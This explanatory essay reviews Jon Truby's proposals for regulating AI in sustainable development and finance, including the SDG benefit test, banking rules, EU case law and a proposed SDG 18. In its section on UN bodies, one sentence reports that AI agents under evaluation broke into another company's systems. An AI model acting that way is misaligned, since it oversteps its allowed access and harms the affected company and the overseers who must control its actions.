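# Jon Truby's proposals for governing AI in sustainable development and finance

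## Who Jon Truby is and why he wants AI regulated before it causes harm

Jon Truby is a law scholar at the National University of Singapore who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence, financial technology and sustainable development. Since 2018 he has proposed, alone and with colleagues, ways to govern new technologies, usually with rules that take effect before a technology has done serious harm. He calls such rules proactive or pre-emptive, as opposed to reactive rules, which lawmakers write after the damage is done. His AI proposals include a legal requirement that AI benefit the United Nations' development goals, rules for AI in banks, protection against copies of consumers built from data, and supervised testing of high-risk systems.

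### Career

According to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile*, Truby took his law degree at Newcastle, practised at a large commercial firm in the City of London, and then returned for a doctorate (2008–2011) on environmental tax law and its effect on behaviour. From 2010 to 2023 he was an associate professor at Qatar University, where he directed the Centre for Law and Development. His earlier publications deal with aviation taxes, emissions trading and money laundering. He wrote about Bitcoin's energy use in 2018 and began publishing his main articles on AI in 2020.

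One grant from the Qatar National Research Fund paid for the two 2020 articles that set out his general case. Neither article promotes Qatar's interests in particular, and the funding has no visible effect on the argument.

By May 2025 Truby was a visiting research associate professor at the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore. That month the International Law Association, a worldwide society of lawyers, approved a new committee on AI and technology law with a four-year mandate and appointed him its chair (NUS Centre for International Law, *ILA Executive Council approves new ILA Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). By May 2026 he also held the UNESCO Chair on AI Law and Sustainability, a UNESCO-approved university programme whose subjects include accountable AI and AI's environmental impact (NUS Centre for International Law, *Dr Jon Truby appointed UNESCO Chair on Artificial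 Intelligence Law and Sustainability*). He also sits on the expert group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries (OECD, *Jon Truby, PhD*). These posts give him an audience among officials but no power to make rules.

### Some terms

In 2015, UN member states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), divided into 169 targets, to be met by 2030. They cover poverty, health, climate and much else. Truby draws mostly on targets related to finance, such as giving everyone access to banking (part of Goal 8) and reducing flows of criminal money (part of Goal 16).

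The OECD adopted five AI Principles in May 2019. Under these principles, AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect human values and fairness; be transparent and explainable; and be robust, secure and safe; and the people who build and run it should be accountable for it. The principles are not binding, and Truby wants governments to turn them into law.

A black box is an AI system that reaches decisions in a way people cannot follow. Suppose a bank's model finds that borrowers from certain streets default more often and starts refusing applicants who live there. The applicant sees only the refusal, and the bank's staff may be unable to explain it. An algorithmic audit checks such a system's inputs, outputs or design against set requirements. Auditors can do some of this without knowing how the system works internally, for example by submitting applications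 that differ only in the address and comparing the answers. Truby wants audits to continue for as long as a system is in use, because a system that keeps learning may later fail a test it once passed.

Risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act of 2024, imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses of AI. A spam filter would face few or no duties, while a system that screens job applicants would face many.

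### The argument of the two 2020 articles

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence to benefit the UN Sustainable Development Goals*, Truby argued for regulating AI in developing countries before it causes harm. He and two colleagues from the same centre in Qatar, Brown and Dahdal, made the same argument for the financial sector in *Banking on AI* (2020).

The reasoning in both is much the same. Companies already let experimental AI make important decisions about people, and the standards written specifically for AI are voluntary. Sooner or later one of these systems will do serious harm, the public will be outraged, and lawmakers will rush out badly designed restrictions that block useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Modest binding rules now would make both the harm and the crackdown less likely. The argument therefore applies to industry as well as consumers, because a company that hopes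 to be building AI in ten years has reason to want a moderate law today.

AI was already partly regulated in 2020, so Truby overstates the problem when he writes of a "wild west". Truby and colleagues grant that financial and data protection laws already covered AI in banks. They quote Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Truby himself reports that a Finnish tribunal had found the statistical profiling of credit applicants by gender, age and language to be illegal discrimination. But no country had put developers or banks under a significant legal duty to follow the international AI principles, so no regulator was checking whether they did.

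Truby rules out leaving the checking to the companies because, he writes, Big Tech "has proven beyond doubt that it cannot be trusted to self-regulate". His evidence is that authorities had investigated, and sometimes fined, Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple over competition, data protection, state aid or tax. He gives most space to Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that obtained personal information on more than 87 million Facebook users. Truby states that the data was used to manipulate voters in the Brexit referendum, but the UK Information Commissioner later concluded, in October 2020, that the firm had not been involved in that campaign beyond some initial enquiries. The case is still an example of a breach of users' privacy.

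Most of the offences on Truby's list were breaches of binding law. They are good evidence that a voluntary code would fail with these companies, but also evidence that a binding one can fail, at least until somebody investigates. The audits are therefore more important to his case than the rules themselves. The list covers only four American technology companies, so it is weak evidence of how a bank in Doha or a start-up in Nairobi would behave. *Banking on AI* makes its case without using the list.

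Truby's wording on the likelihood of serious harm shifts. Near the start of the SDG article, he writes that it "may be inevitable" that the risk comes about, but in the conclusion he calls it inevitable. The evidence in between concerns biased software, including tools that rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white ones. These harms were serious, but they had already happened, and Truby remarks that they had gone "relatively unnoticed". This is a problem for his argument, because if AI can damage people's lives for years without an outcry, then harm does not reliably lead to outrage, and the argument needs a more visible disaster. *Banking on AI* describes a possible one, a shock that spreads through financial firms whose data and systems depend on one another. The paper shows how such a shock could spread but does not estimate how likely it is.

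### The lesson of 2008

The whole argument depends on the claim that disaster brings excessive law, and that claim rests largely on an analogy with the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Truby and colleagues write that regulators reacted to the crisis with a large and often unpredictable increase in rules, which raised costs and penalties and changed how banks operate. They expect a crash caused by AI to set off a similar "knee-jerk regulatory backlash".

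The analogy with the 2008 financial crisis is weaker than it looks. Banks were among the most heavily regulated businesses in the world before the crisis. Truby and his co-authors blame poor internal governance and regulators who tolerated too much risk, so the crisis is an example of early rules that failed. They describe the later laws as burdensome without asking whether those laws made banks safer. They also say the new rules helped to create "RegTech", an industry that sells compliance software, so some innovation survived the backlash. Their list of post-crisis burdens includes the GDPR, a privacy law that did not result from the crisis. Nuclear power would have been a better precedent, because Italy and Germany turned against the technology altogether after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

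*Banking on AI* also concedes a point that fits poorly with its opening pages. Strict rules could come from a backlash after an economic shock or from cautious policymakers who act first, and in 2020 the authors thought the second more likely. If so, the main issue was the quality of those early rules rather than the prospect of a backlash.

### Whether early rules fix on the wrong risks

The classic objection to early rules is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change how it develops but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. For AI, this means that a legislature acting early may target the wrong dangers and give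 companies duties that protect nobody.

Truby does not discuss Collingridge, but his arguments address both halves of the dilemma. He argues that AI has spread so fast that society has had no opportunity to decide whether it wants it, and that every year of waiting makes the systems harder to remove. He also says lawmakers can regulate early without guessing at the risks, because they can start from principles that governments have already agreed on, and that the rules can stay light enough not to discourage investment.

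The appeal to agreed principles only partly supports his case. Fairness, safety and transparency were sensible aims in 2019 and still are, but a court cannot enforce "transparency" until someone specifies how much is required, from whom, and for which systems. JD Supra's *AI Watch* points out that the OECD's text does not sort AI by risk, so a legislature that wants risk-based rules has to do the sorting itself and may guess wrong. It could keep the law vague instead. The law firm White & Case says broad wording lets a law adapt to later technology but leaves businesses unsure what they must do and may delay long-term investment. Truby and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they ask whether regulators should monitor risks to the whole economy or the conduct of individual firms, but they don't answer the question.

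Truby's claim that his scheme need not be a "bureaucratic nightmare" is harder to accept. The same article proposes continual audits, certificates for programmers, duties to ensure the accuracy of training data, and limits on the sale or use of non-compliant software from abroad, all on top of the requirement to benefit the SDGs. Together these would be a noticeable burden for a small company. The certificates also illustrate Collingridge's point, because they would regulate the people who write code and so become less effective as AI systems write more of it.

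The EU's AI Act is a later, larger example. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 had no specific duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Legislators added them during negotiations that were still under way when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Had the EU finished the law a year or two sooner, it would have lacked those duties when chatbots came into wide use. A defender of Truby can fairly reply that the EU did amend its draft, and that having a draft to amend was an advantage.

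### What lawmakers did between 2020 and 2026

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 without an AI catastrophe to prompt it. That fits the concession in *Banking on AI* better than the warning about outrage. The EU has since moved to ease and delay parts of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Truby's articles attribute over-regulation to panic, but the European case suggests that calm legislators can also write rules they soon find too heavy, or at least too heavy to apply on time. He could answer that the EU's rules were not the modest kind he had in mind, but he would then need to explain how lawmakers can tell in advance which rules are modest.

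More than six years after the two articles were published, the United States, which has the leading AI companies, has seen neither the early federal law they recommend nor the crackdown they predict. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but Congress has passed none of them. This does not refute the prediction, which has no date, but it does mean that a government could reasonably have waited several years and learned a good deal in the meantime.

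Southeast Asia, where Truby now does much of his work, is divided between binding and voluntary AI rules. Vietnam was the first country in the region to pass a binding AI law, which has four tiers of risk, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in Southeast Asia*. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* notes that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide for member states is still voluntary and has no means of enforcement.

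### His recent statements

Truby still wants binding duties, though he now argues for them more often on environmental grounds. In October 2025, ahead of the AI summit that India was to host in February 2026, he wrote a post titled *People, Planet, Progress* for the OECD's AI policy site. He complained that reporting on the emissions of AI computing was mostly voluntary and relied on "unaudited self-reporting". He wanted governments to count those emissions in their national climate plans, agree on common measures, and set efficiency standards for data centres and chips. He repeated his call to act "proactively" but left out his earlier warning of a public backlash. This makes his case stronger, because the energy use of data centres is a problem that already exists and that engineers can measure.

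The summit ended with a declaration and two voluntary commitments on frontier AI rather than binding rules, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

Truby made the same argument in a lecture in Hanoi on 20 May 2026. He said that AI could help ASEAN countries with farming, health and clean energy, but only under enforceable governance, and that states must measure, disclose and regulate its environmental costs. This summary comes from the NUS Centre for International Law's *UNESCO Chair ASEAN Lecture Series in Vietnam* (2026), which he helped to write. He raised the question of minimum audit and disclosure duties at a UN roundtable in Hanoi on 8 June, according to the Centre's *Dr Jon Truby Participates as Catalyst Speaker*. Two days later he joined a workshop in Cambridge on "law-following AI", meaning AI agents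 designed to obey human laws. The Centre's *Dr Jon Truby participates in Cambridge University Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* lists the workshop's questions, such as which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, but attributes no answers to him.

Truby's emphasis has changed on how much one government can do alone. In 2020 he preferred international coordination but thought a large market could do much by itself, because if the EU banned non-compliant software, developers everywhere would adapt to keep selling there. In the 2025 post he warns that if only a few countries require energy disclosures, companies may move their operations to places with looser rules. The two positions are compatible, since a country can block a product at its border but can't stop a data centre from opening in another state. For a government deciding whether to go first, this means that a rule on what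 companies may sell can work if its market is large, but a rule on where and how they run their computers needs other countries to agree.

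## A legal requirement that AI benefit the Sustainable Development Goals

The most unusual proposal in Truby's 2020 article on the SDGs is a "sustainable development test" that would legally require developers to build AI with a clear benefit to the SDGs. Auditors would regularly check that the benefit remained. Most AI rules instead forbid harms or require precautions, and Truby wanted those too. He supported the proposal with three examples, mostly from finance, and tied each to one goal.

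### Laundered money and exported profits

Goal 16 includes a target to reduce illicit flows of money. Enforcement agencies use AI to detect possible money laundering among huge numbers of ordinary transactions, and human investigators follow up. Truby worries that a gang with a stolen copy of the software could test planned transfers on it, adjusting the amounts and accounts until they raised no alarm, before moving the money. He thinks the risk is greater in developing countries, where data protection may be weak and criminals can bribe or threaten the officers who use the system. He proposes protecting the training data, restricting staff access, reporting breaches in real time, and building in a failsafe that takes the software offline if someone tries to copy it.

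These are sensible precautions, though Truby gives no example of such a theft. The benefit test adds no protection here, because anti-laundering software already serves Goal 16 and a thief would not apply for approval. His call for transparency could even backfire if it means telling the public how the software flags a transfer, since launderers would learn this too. An agency could safely explain it to a regulator, but Truby does not say whether he means transparency to regulators or to the public.

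Goal 10, on inequality, is the basis of his complaint that AI-driven businesses take data and profits out of developing countries. His examples are Jumia, an online retailer known as the "Amazon of Africa", which critics stopped considering African-owned after it listed in New York, and Uber, which creates work for drivers but takes business from local taxi firms and sends the profits to its owners abroad. Truby concedes that this is "a feature of the global economy". He wants developing countries to insist on transparent decisions, lack of bias, ethical governance and a commitment to national development. But a ride-hailing app can be transparent and unbiased and still send its commission overseas. Tax, competition law and local ownership rules would affect that directly. The article proposes none of them, which is surprising because Truby's doctorate was in tax law.

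### The Finnish credit decision

Credit is the example with the best evidence. Target 8.10 is to widen access to banking, and Truby cites a World Bank count of 1.7 billion adults without an account. Automated lending could reach many of them cheaply, but it could also reject people because of the group they belong to, as happened in Finland.

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused him. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no record of missed payments, so the system scored him on his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. It gave each group points according to how often its members had bad credit records. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.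 The company did not ask about his income. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018, the date given in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice from the EU's data protection board (EDPB). The tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a €100,000 fine, payable only if Svea Ekonomi did not change its practice within six months, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

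Truby reads the decision as requiring a human to look at each application, unless lenders can develop individual profiles. That exception matters more than he suggests, because the tribunal objected to a decision based only on statistics about groups. AlgorithmWatch reports that lenders may still assess applicants automatically if they give more weight to the person's own circumstances. A lender could therefore comply by using a fully automated system that checked income and payment history, but not by just having a clerk approve the old scores.

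The case also complicates the argument for new AI law, because Finland's existing Non-Discrimination Act was enough to stop the practice. But the ruling came more than two and a half years after the refusal, and only because one customer demanded reasons from a company that at first said it owed him none. Equinet reported that the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman believed other lenders used similar scoring. An auditor who submitted the same application twice, once as a man and once as a woman, could have found the problem in an afternoon. That is a good argument for Truby's audits, and it doesn't depend on the SDGs.

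### How the remedies would work

Truby wants governments to write the OECD AI Principles into regulation. He bases his requirement that AI benefit the Sustainable Development Goals on the first principle, which says that AI should drive sustainable development. A developer would have to show compliance with all the principles, including this benefit, before sale and at every later audit.

For the audits, he points to tools that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority had collected for banks. One compares a system's results for advantaged and disadvantaged groups. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the tool reports the gap. A second tool then shifts the cut-off scores until the gap is as small as possible.

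He would also regulate programmers as a profession, like engineers or doctors. They would have to pass tests or take courses on bias and diversity, and universities would have to teach the subject to keep their accreditation. Companies that outsource coding to poorer countries would have to check their contractors, as some industries already do for child labour. Truby looked at existing AI certificates and found none that covered equality or the SDGs. But the Finnish case suggests that regulating programmers would often not solve the problem. The points for sex and language were part of the scoring method, and a better-trained programmer would have had little power to remove them if the company wanted them there.

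Truby modelled his market ban on non-compliant software on the EU's vehicle emission standards, which also influence carmakers outside Europe. A laboratory can measure a car's emissions in grams per kilometre, but nobody has an equivalent unit for benefit to the SDGs. Even with such a unit, firms may cheat. Among the works Truby cites for the comparison is his own article with Kratsas about Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Researchers caught the company by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, which is another reason to continue audits after approval.

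### The study behind the numbers

Truby relies on *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) to show that AI can both help and harm the goals. Its ten authors divided the goals among themselves by expertise and looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets. A colleague who had not worked on a given goal then challenged the findings for it, and they discussed them until they agreed. They needed only one study to record a link between AI and a target.

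Truby reports that AI could help 128 targets and harm 58. Those figures come from a draft that Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) posted online. The published version, which has the same title, lists 134 targets helped (79%) and 59 harmed (35%). The difference is too small to affect his argument.

Vinuesa and colleagues also weighted each link by the quality of its best evidence, so that a general, data-based study counted fully and a speculative one counted a quarter. With this weighting, the share of targets helped fell to 71%, and the share harmed fell further, to 23%. They warn that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, and that harms may take longer to show up. Many of the positive results came from laboratories or prototypes, and the search predates today's chatbots and AI agents. The study is good evidence that AI can affect most of the goals in some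 way, but it doesn't measure the size of any effect, so subtracting the 59 targets harmed from the 134 helped doesn't give a net benefit.

The two totals add up to 193, but there are only 169 targets, so at least 24 must be on both lists. Target 1.1, on extreme poverty, is one of them. AI can help aid reach poor areas by finding them in satellite images, but it can also shut poor people out of jobs by raising the qualifications required. A law that requires AI to benefit the SDGs therefore needs a way to handle systems that both help and harm, sometimes on the same target.

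Vinuesa and colleagues favour regulation, but they think legislators need to understand AI first. They say that policy written without this understanding is "likely to be ineffective at best and counterproductive at worst". Their warning applies to anyone who wants binding rules early, including Truby.

### Trying the test on a lender

Suppose a company launches an AI lender that judges applicants by their mobile phone records in a country where 40% of townspeople and 20% of villagers have bank accounts. Three years later, 70% of townspeople and 30% of villagers have accounts. Both groups are better off, and the wider access to banking clearly advances target 8.10. But the gap between the groups has doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points, and target 10.3 calls for less inequality of outcome, so it is unclear whether the lender has met the legal requirement.

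If a benefit to any one goal is enough, the lender meets the requirement, but so would the maker of almost any other product. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, a systematic review, linked 44.4% of the uses it covered directly to Goal 9 (industry and innovation), 1.2% to Goal 10 (inequality) and none to Goal 1 (poverty). A developer that had to name a goal would choose Goal 9 and change nothing. If the law instead forbids harm to any goal, the lender fails, and the villagers who would have opened their first accounts do not get them. A regulator could weigh gains against losses, but it would have to decide how many new accounts make up for each extra point of inequality. Neither Truby's proposals nor the SDGs include a rule for this.

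Truby could answer that the OECD's fairness principle, applied alongside the benefit test, would catch a biased lender. It would catch some, but the gap might have an innocent cause, such as villagers using their phones less and so giving the system less data. The auditors could lower the cut-off score for villagers, as the Hong Kong tool would, but some would then take on loans they can't repay. The lender would also be treating applicants differently because of where they live, which was part of what the Finnish tribunal objected to.

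The article sets no minimum benefit either, so it is unclear whether a hundred new customers would be enough or a hundred thousand would be needed. It also sometimes requires a beneficial purpose and sometimes an actual benefit. A company can easily state a purpose, but to prove a benefit it would have to show what would have happened without its product, which few start-ups could do before launch.

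Read literally, the requirement would also ban harmless software that serves none of the goals, such as a chess program or a photo filter, unless its makers came up with a contribution to sustainable development. Truby surely did not intend this, since he is concerned with systems that make important decisions about people. Limiting the requirement to those systems would solve most of the problem, but he does not do so.

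A requirement that AI benefit the SDGs is too vague to enforce fairly as a condition for selling AI at all, but a narrower duty might work. The law could require developers of high-stakes systems to name the targets their product is likely to help or harm, publish results for each affected group, and correct serious harms. Governments could also favour SDG benefits when they buy or subsidise AI, because they already choose between bidders and would only need to decide which offer is better.

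### A proposed eighteenth goal

Truby has since proposed a different way to connect AI and the SDGs, in an article with Zaidan, Imad Antoine Ibrahim and Thomas Hoppe in the April 2026 issue of *Technology in Society*. *Hybrid global governance for responsible and inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Zaidan et al., 2026) calls for an SDG 18 on responsible and inclusive AI. The new goal would apply across the existing seventeen and cover human-centred values, environmental stewardship and shared oversight. It would also combine four approaches that the authors think have developed too separately: general principles, human rights, risk tiers and ethics.

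*Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals* (Goh and Vinuesa, 2021) supported an eighteenth goal, on digital technologies, before the article was published. It also argued that regulation should deal with concrete applications rather than AI in general. A focus on concrete applications would have helped the 2020 benefit test.

Zaidan and colleagues choose soft law, commitments that no court can enforce, because they think states could agree to it. It would also fit within existing international institutions, as the Centre for International Law's *Hybrid Global Governance for Responsible and Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* notes. In 2020 Truby wanted the UN to adopt standards that every signatory would put into national regulation, and he dismissed voluntary standards for companies as useless. The two positions are compatible, because SDGs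 are addressed to governments, and a government that accepted SDG 18 could still pass binding laws for companies, which Truby continues to support. But the international part of his programme has become much weaker. The new goal also would not settle conflicts between the old ones, and it would give the lender one more goal to satisfy.

A good argument for using the UN is that each developing country has a vote in the General Assembly. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, points out that developed countries direct most international work on AI governance and that many developing countries have little influence over it.

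The timing is bad, though. Governments took about three years, from the Rio conference of June 2012 to September 2015, to agree on the existing seventeen goals. At that pace, a goal they began to negotiate in 2027 would be ready in 2030, when the others expire. The existing goals are also "significantly off track", according to the United Nations University's *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Save the SDGs on Its Own* (2026), so governments have reason to resist another. SDG 18 makes more sense as a proposal for whatever follows the SDGs, which UN members have agreed to start discussing in September 2027. Individual countries can adopt their own eighteenth goal sooner, as Laos has done on unexploded bombs and Brazil on racial equality.

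American opposition is a harder obstacle. In March 2025 the United States told the General Assembly that it "rejects and denounces" the SDGs, and that September a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that it also rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States has no veto in the Assembly, so other countries could adopt SDG 18 without it, but the home government of most leading AI companies would then have rejected the goal. Soft law avoids the need to ratify a treaty, but it works through political pressure, which the United States has already said it will not apply.

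The UN has set up other bodies for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments were due to meet in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The report in effect describes the Collingridge dilemma, that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The panel could supply some of the measurements that Truby's benefit test lacked, but it may have priorities other than development goals such as bank accounts for villagers. Its first thematic brief, summarised in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging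 Face.

Smaller coalitions can move faster than the UN. In June 2025, more than 40 representatives of governments, companies, civil society and research institutions endorsed the Hamburg Declaration on Responsible AI for the SDGs, according to IISD, a sustainability think tank. The declaration contains much of what SDG 18 would, without requiring a new goal, but it covers only those who chose to endorse it.

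### AI's environmental cost

The 2020 article barely covers the energy that AI uses, although this could make a product set back Goal 13, on climate, even as it helps Goal 8. Truby addresses the subject in later work, such as his 2025 post on emissions reporting. In his lecture *International Law Responses to Planetary Threats*, Truby (2025) presented AI as both an environmental problem and a solution, and listed treaties and soft law among the possible responses. He has since discussed carbon emissions and electronic waste in an interview with UNESCO. The Centre for International Law's *Jon Truby featured by UNESCO in a new conversation on AI law* summarises the interview.

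Data centres that support AI could use up to 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about as much as Japan uses now, according to a United Nations University report described in Digital Watch's *UN warns of AI's growing environmental footprint*. A regulator could use a meter to check compliance with a limit on electricity or water use, but couldn't measure benefit to the SDGs that way.

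## Rules for AI in banks and for digital copies of consumers

In *Banking on AI*, Truby, Brown and Dahdal want lawmakers to turn the international AI principles into binding rules for finance. They do not propose a benefit test. The rules would apply consistently to three uses of AI: by banks to serve customers, for example to decide on loans or recommend investments; by banks to comply with the law, for example to search for suspicious payments; and by regulators to supervise banks.

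### One set of rules for three uses

Truby and colleagues expect damage if the law is too lenient on any of the three uses of AI. If it favours regulators, for example by letting their software search for money laundering without human oversight, firms may have to answer automated queries about transactions that a human official would have understood at once. Truby and colleagues call this economic waste. If it favours firms' compliance systems, a bank could send its regulator reports that none of its staff had looked at, and the staff would stop caring whether the bank obeyed the law. If it favours AI in customer service, firms may grow careless with personal data, discriminate, and leave security holes that eventually threaten the whole market.

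All three scenarios are plausible, but the article gives no example of a country that tilted its rules in one of these ways and suffered for it. Consistent principles also don't have to mean identical duties. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts software that detects financial fraud. Its preamble also says that financial intelligence units, the public bodies that analyse reports of suspected money laundering, should not count as high-risk law enforcement users when they do this administrative work. The EU chose the kind of imbalance that the article warns against. That choice is defensible, since an investigator can check an alert before anyone acts on it. But the article's concern has some merit, because a customer whose bank freezes her account after a false alarm may be worse off than one who doesn't get a loan.

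### Refusing a whole district

The article then discusses three problems for customers, beginning with discrimination. Its main example is a lender whose AI links defaults to borrowers' addresses.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people from one district apply for loans. In that district 12% of borrowers default, and the bank refuses any group with a default rate above 8%, so it turns down all 1,000 applicants. The bank's estimate for the district is accurate, but it wrongly refuses the 880 people who would have repaid.

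Now suppose the bank also looks at income and payment history, and finds that 700 of the applicants belong to a group in which 4% (28 people) default. The other 300 account for the remaining 92 defaults, a rate of about 31%. The bank can now lend to the 700, but it still refuses 208 people who would have repaid. Better data about individuals reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, so a law against unfair refusals has to specify which errors it permits, which the article does not attempt to do.

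A bank that refuses loans by district can also fail to notice its mistakes. Once it stops lending in a district, it collects no new repayment records there, so it may never find out that the default rate has fallen to 6%.

Truby and colleagues describe a similar problem in life insurance, where a company might refuse someone because people of the same ethnic origin are more prone to a certain illness. They think it "highly improbable" that a firm would program such bias on purpose and expect the system to learn it from the data. The Finnish lender, however, deliberately gave men fewer points than women. Auditors can find a deliberate rule by reading the scoring method, but they need to test the results to find a bias that the system learned.

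### Advice nobody can explain, and data worth stealing

The second problem is financial advice from a model that nobody can explain. A financial adviser must recommend investments that suit the client and avoid conflicts of interest, but neither the client nor a court can tell whether the adviser did so if the recommendation came from such a model. It is also unclear who should pay for bad advice when the system has changed its own settings since the programmer wrote it. Truby and his co-authors mention a client who lost $20 million through an institution's trading algorithm and took the dispute to London's commercial court. They worry, though, that holding the system's owner liable would lead firms to keep AI permanently under human control and lose some of its benefits. They leave open who should be liable, which is probably the hardest question in the article.

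They suggest that regulators examine the settings a firm gives its AI, because these show what the firm was trying to achieve. That works for an instruction such as "maximise commission", but it would work badly for a modern language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that the developer never chose individually.

The third problem is data security. A bank that keeps everything about its customers in one system creates what the authors call a "honey pot", because a thief needs to break in only once. They also want customers to be able to see and correct the data behind a decision, as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act already allows for credit reports. They would include "alternative data", such as social media posts and online purchases, which lenders can use to judge people who have no credit history. These two aims conflict, because a bank has to collect more data to keep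 every file complete and current, which gives a thief more to steal. A rule that banks may hold only the data they need for a decision would have eased the conflict.

### The case for relying on existing rules

The article contains no draft rules and names no regulator or penalty, although its subtitle refers to mandating a proactive approach. It concludes that the principles are "as good a starting point as any". A finance ministry that agreed with the whole article would still have to write the law itself.

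Existing law may already cover most of what is needed. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), published by the Bank for International Settlements' training and research institute for supervisors, argues that AI mostly brings risks that financial authorities have dealt with for years. A bank must manage its credit risk, treat customers fairly and check its models whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network makes the decision. Lawyers call such rules technology-neutral. The paper also cites an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, in which most respondents planned no new rules on AI in finance.

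Crisanto and colleagues think the existing law mostly works, but they find gaps. Supervisors may need to say how much explanation they expect from a model and when a person must step in. Banks also depend on a few large technology companies for cloud computing and AI, and most supervisors have no direct authority over those companies. When several firms share one service, as when a bank lends through another company's app, it can be hard to tell who is accountable. This is a better list of what new rules should contain than anything in *Banking on AI*.

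Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020) offered a more concrete alternative in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. They proposed making named managers personally responsible for their firms' AI, as several countries had already done for managers more generally after the financial crisis, with independent review committees in some cases. They start from the fact that regulators will never have enough money or expertise to inspect every algorithm. A manager whose own career is at risk has good reason not to buy a system that nobody can explain. But she may approve a system she only thinks she understands, so outside audits would still be useful.

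### Article 22 and the European courts

Truby and colleagues regard Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits fully automated decisions, as the clearest and strongest AI regulation of its time. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The authors quote this correctly, but later in the article they write as if a lender had to meet all three conditions at once. In another passage they say Article 22 forbids fully automated credit decisions altogether. But a lender may let software decide if the applicant explicitly consents and can ask for a human review, give her point of view and contest the result. The strongest rule in their survey is therefore weaker than they suggest, which helps their case for new rules.

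The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened Article 22. In the first of two important cases, a German woman who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how its scoring worked, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. If the court had agreed, the rule would have been easy to avoid, because the agency could deny deciding anything while a bank employee approved whatever the score implied. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

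The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not qualify. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. An applicant from the invented district might learn that she would have got the loan at an address two streets away, which is what she would need to know to challenge the refusal. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much to disclose.

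So a 2016 data protection law gave customers in the EU much of the transparency that Truby and colleagues wanted. This supports the argument for existing rules, but SCHUFA's customer, who had asked about her score in 2018, needed more than five years and a ruling from the EU's highest court to establish that the rule applied.

### Rules for financial firms since 2020

The AI Act classes two of the article's examples as high-risk: AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI that sets prices or judges risks for life and health insurance. According to *AI Meets Financial Regulation* (Passador and Bravi, 2025), providers and users of such systems must, among other duties, manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after its release. These duties resemble the continuing checks that Truby proposed. Passador and Bravi expect large firms to cope but warn that the cost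 could strain smaller ones and push the market towards consolidation. Under the Commission's proposed delay, the duties for credit scoring would start in December 2027 at the latest.

Britain has no equivalent law, and its financial regulators have relied on existing rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach that it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee shared the urgency of Truby's *Banking on AI* but, like Crisanto and colleagues, mostly favoured using existing powers. It wanted the regulators to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks and the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud providers under an existing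 scheme for critical suppliers.

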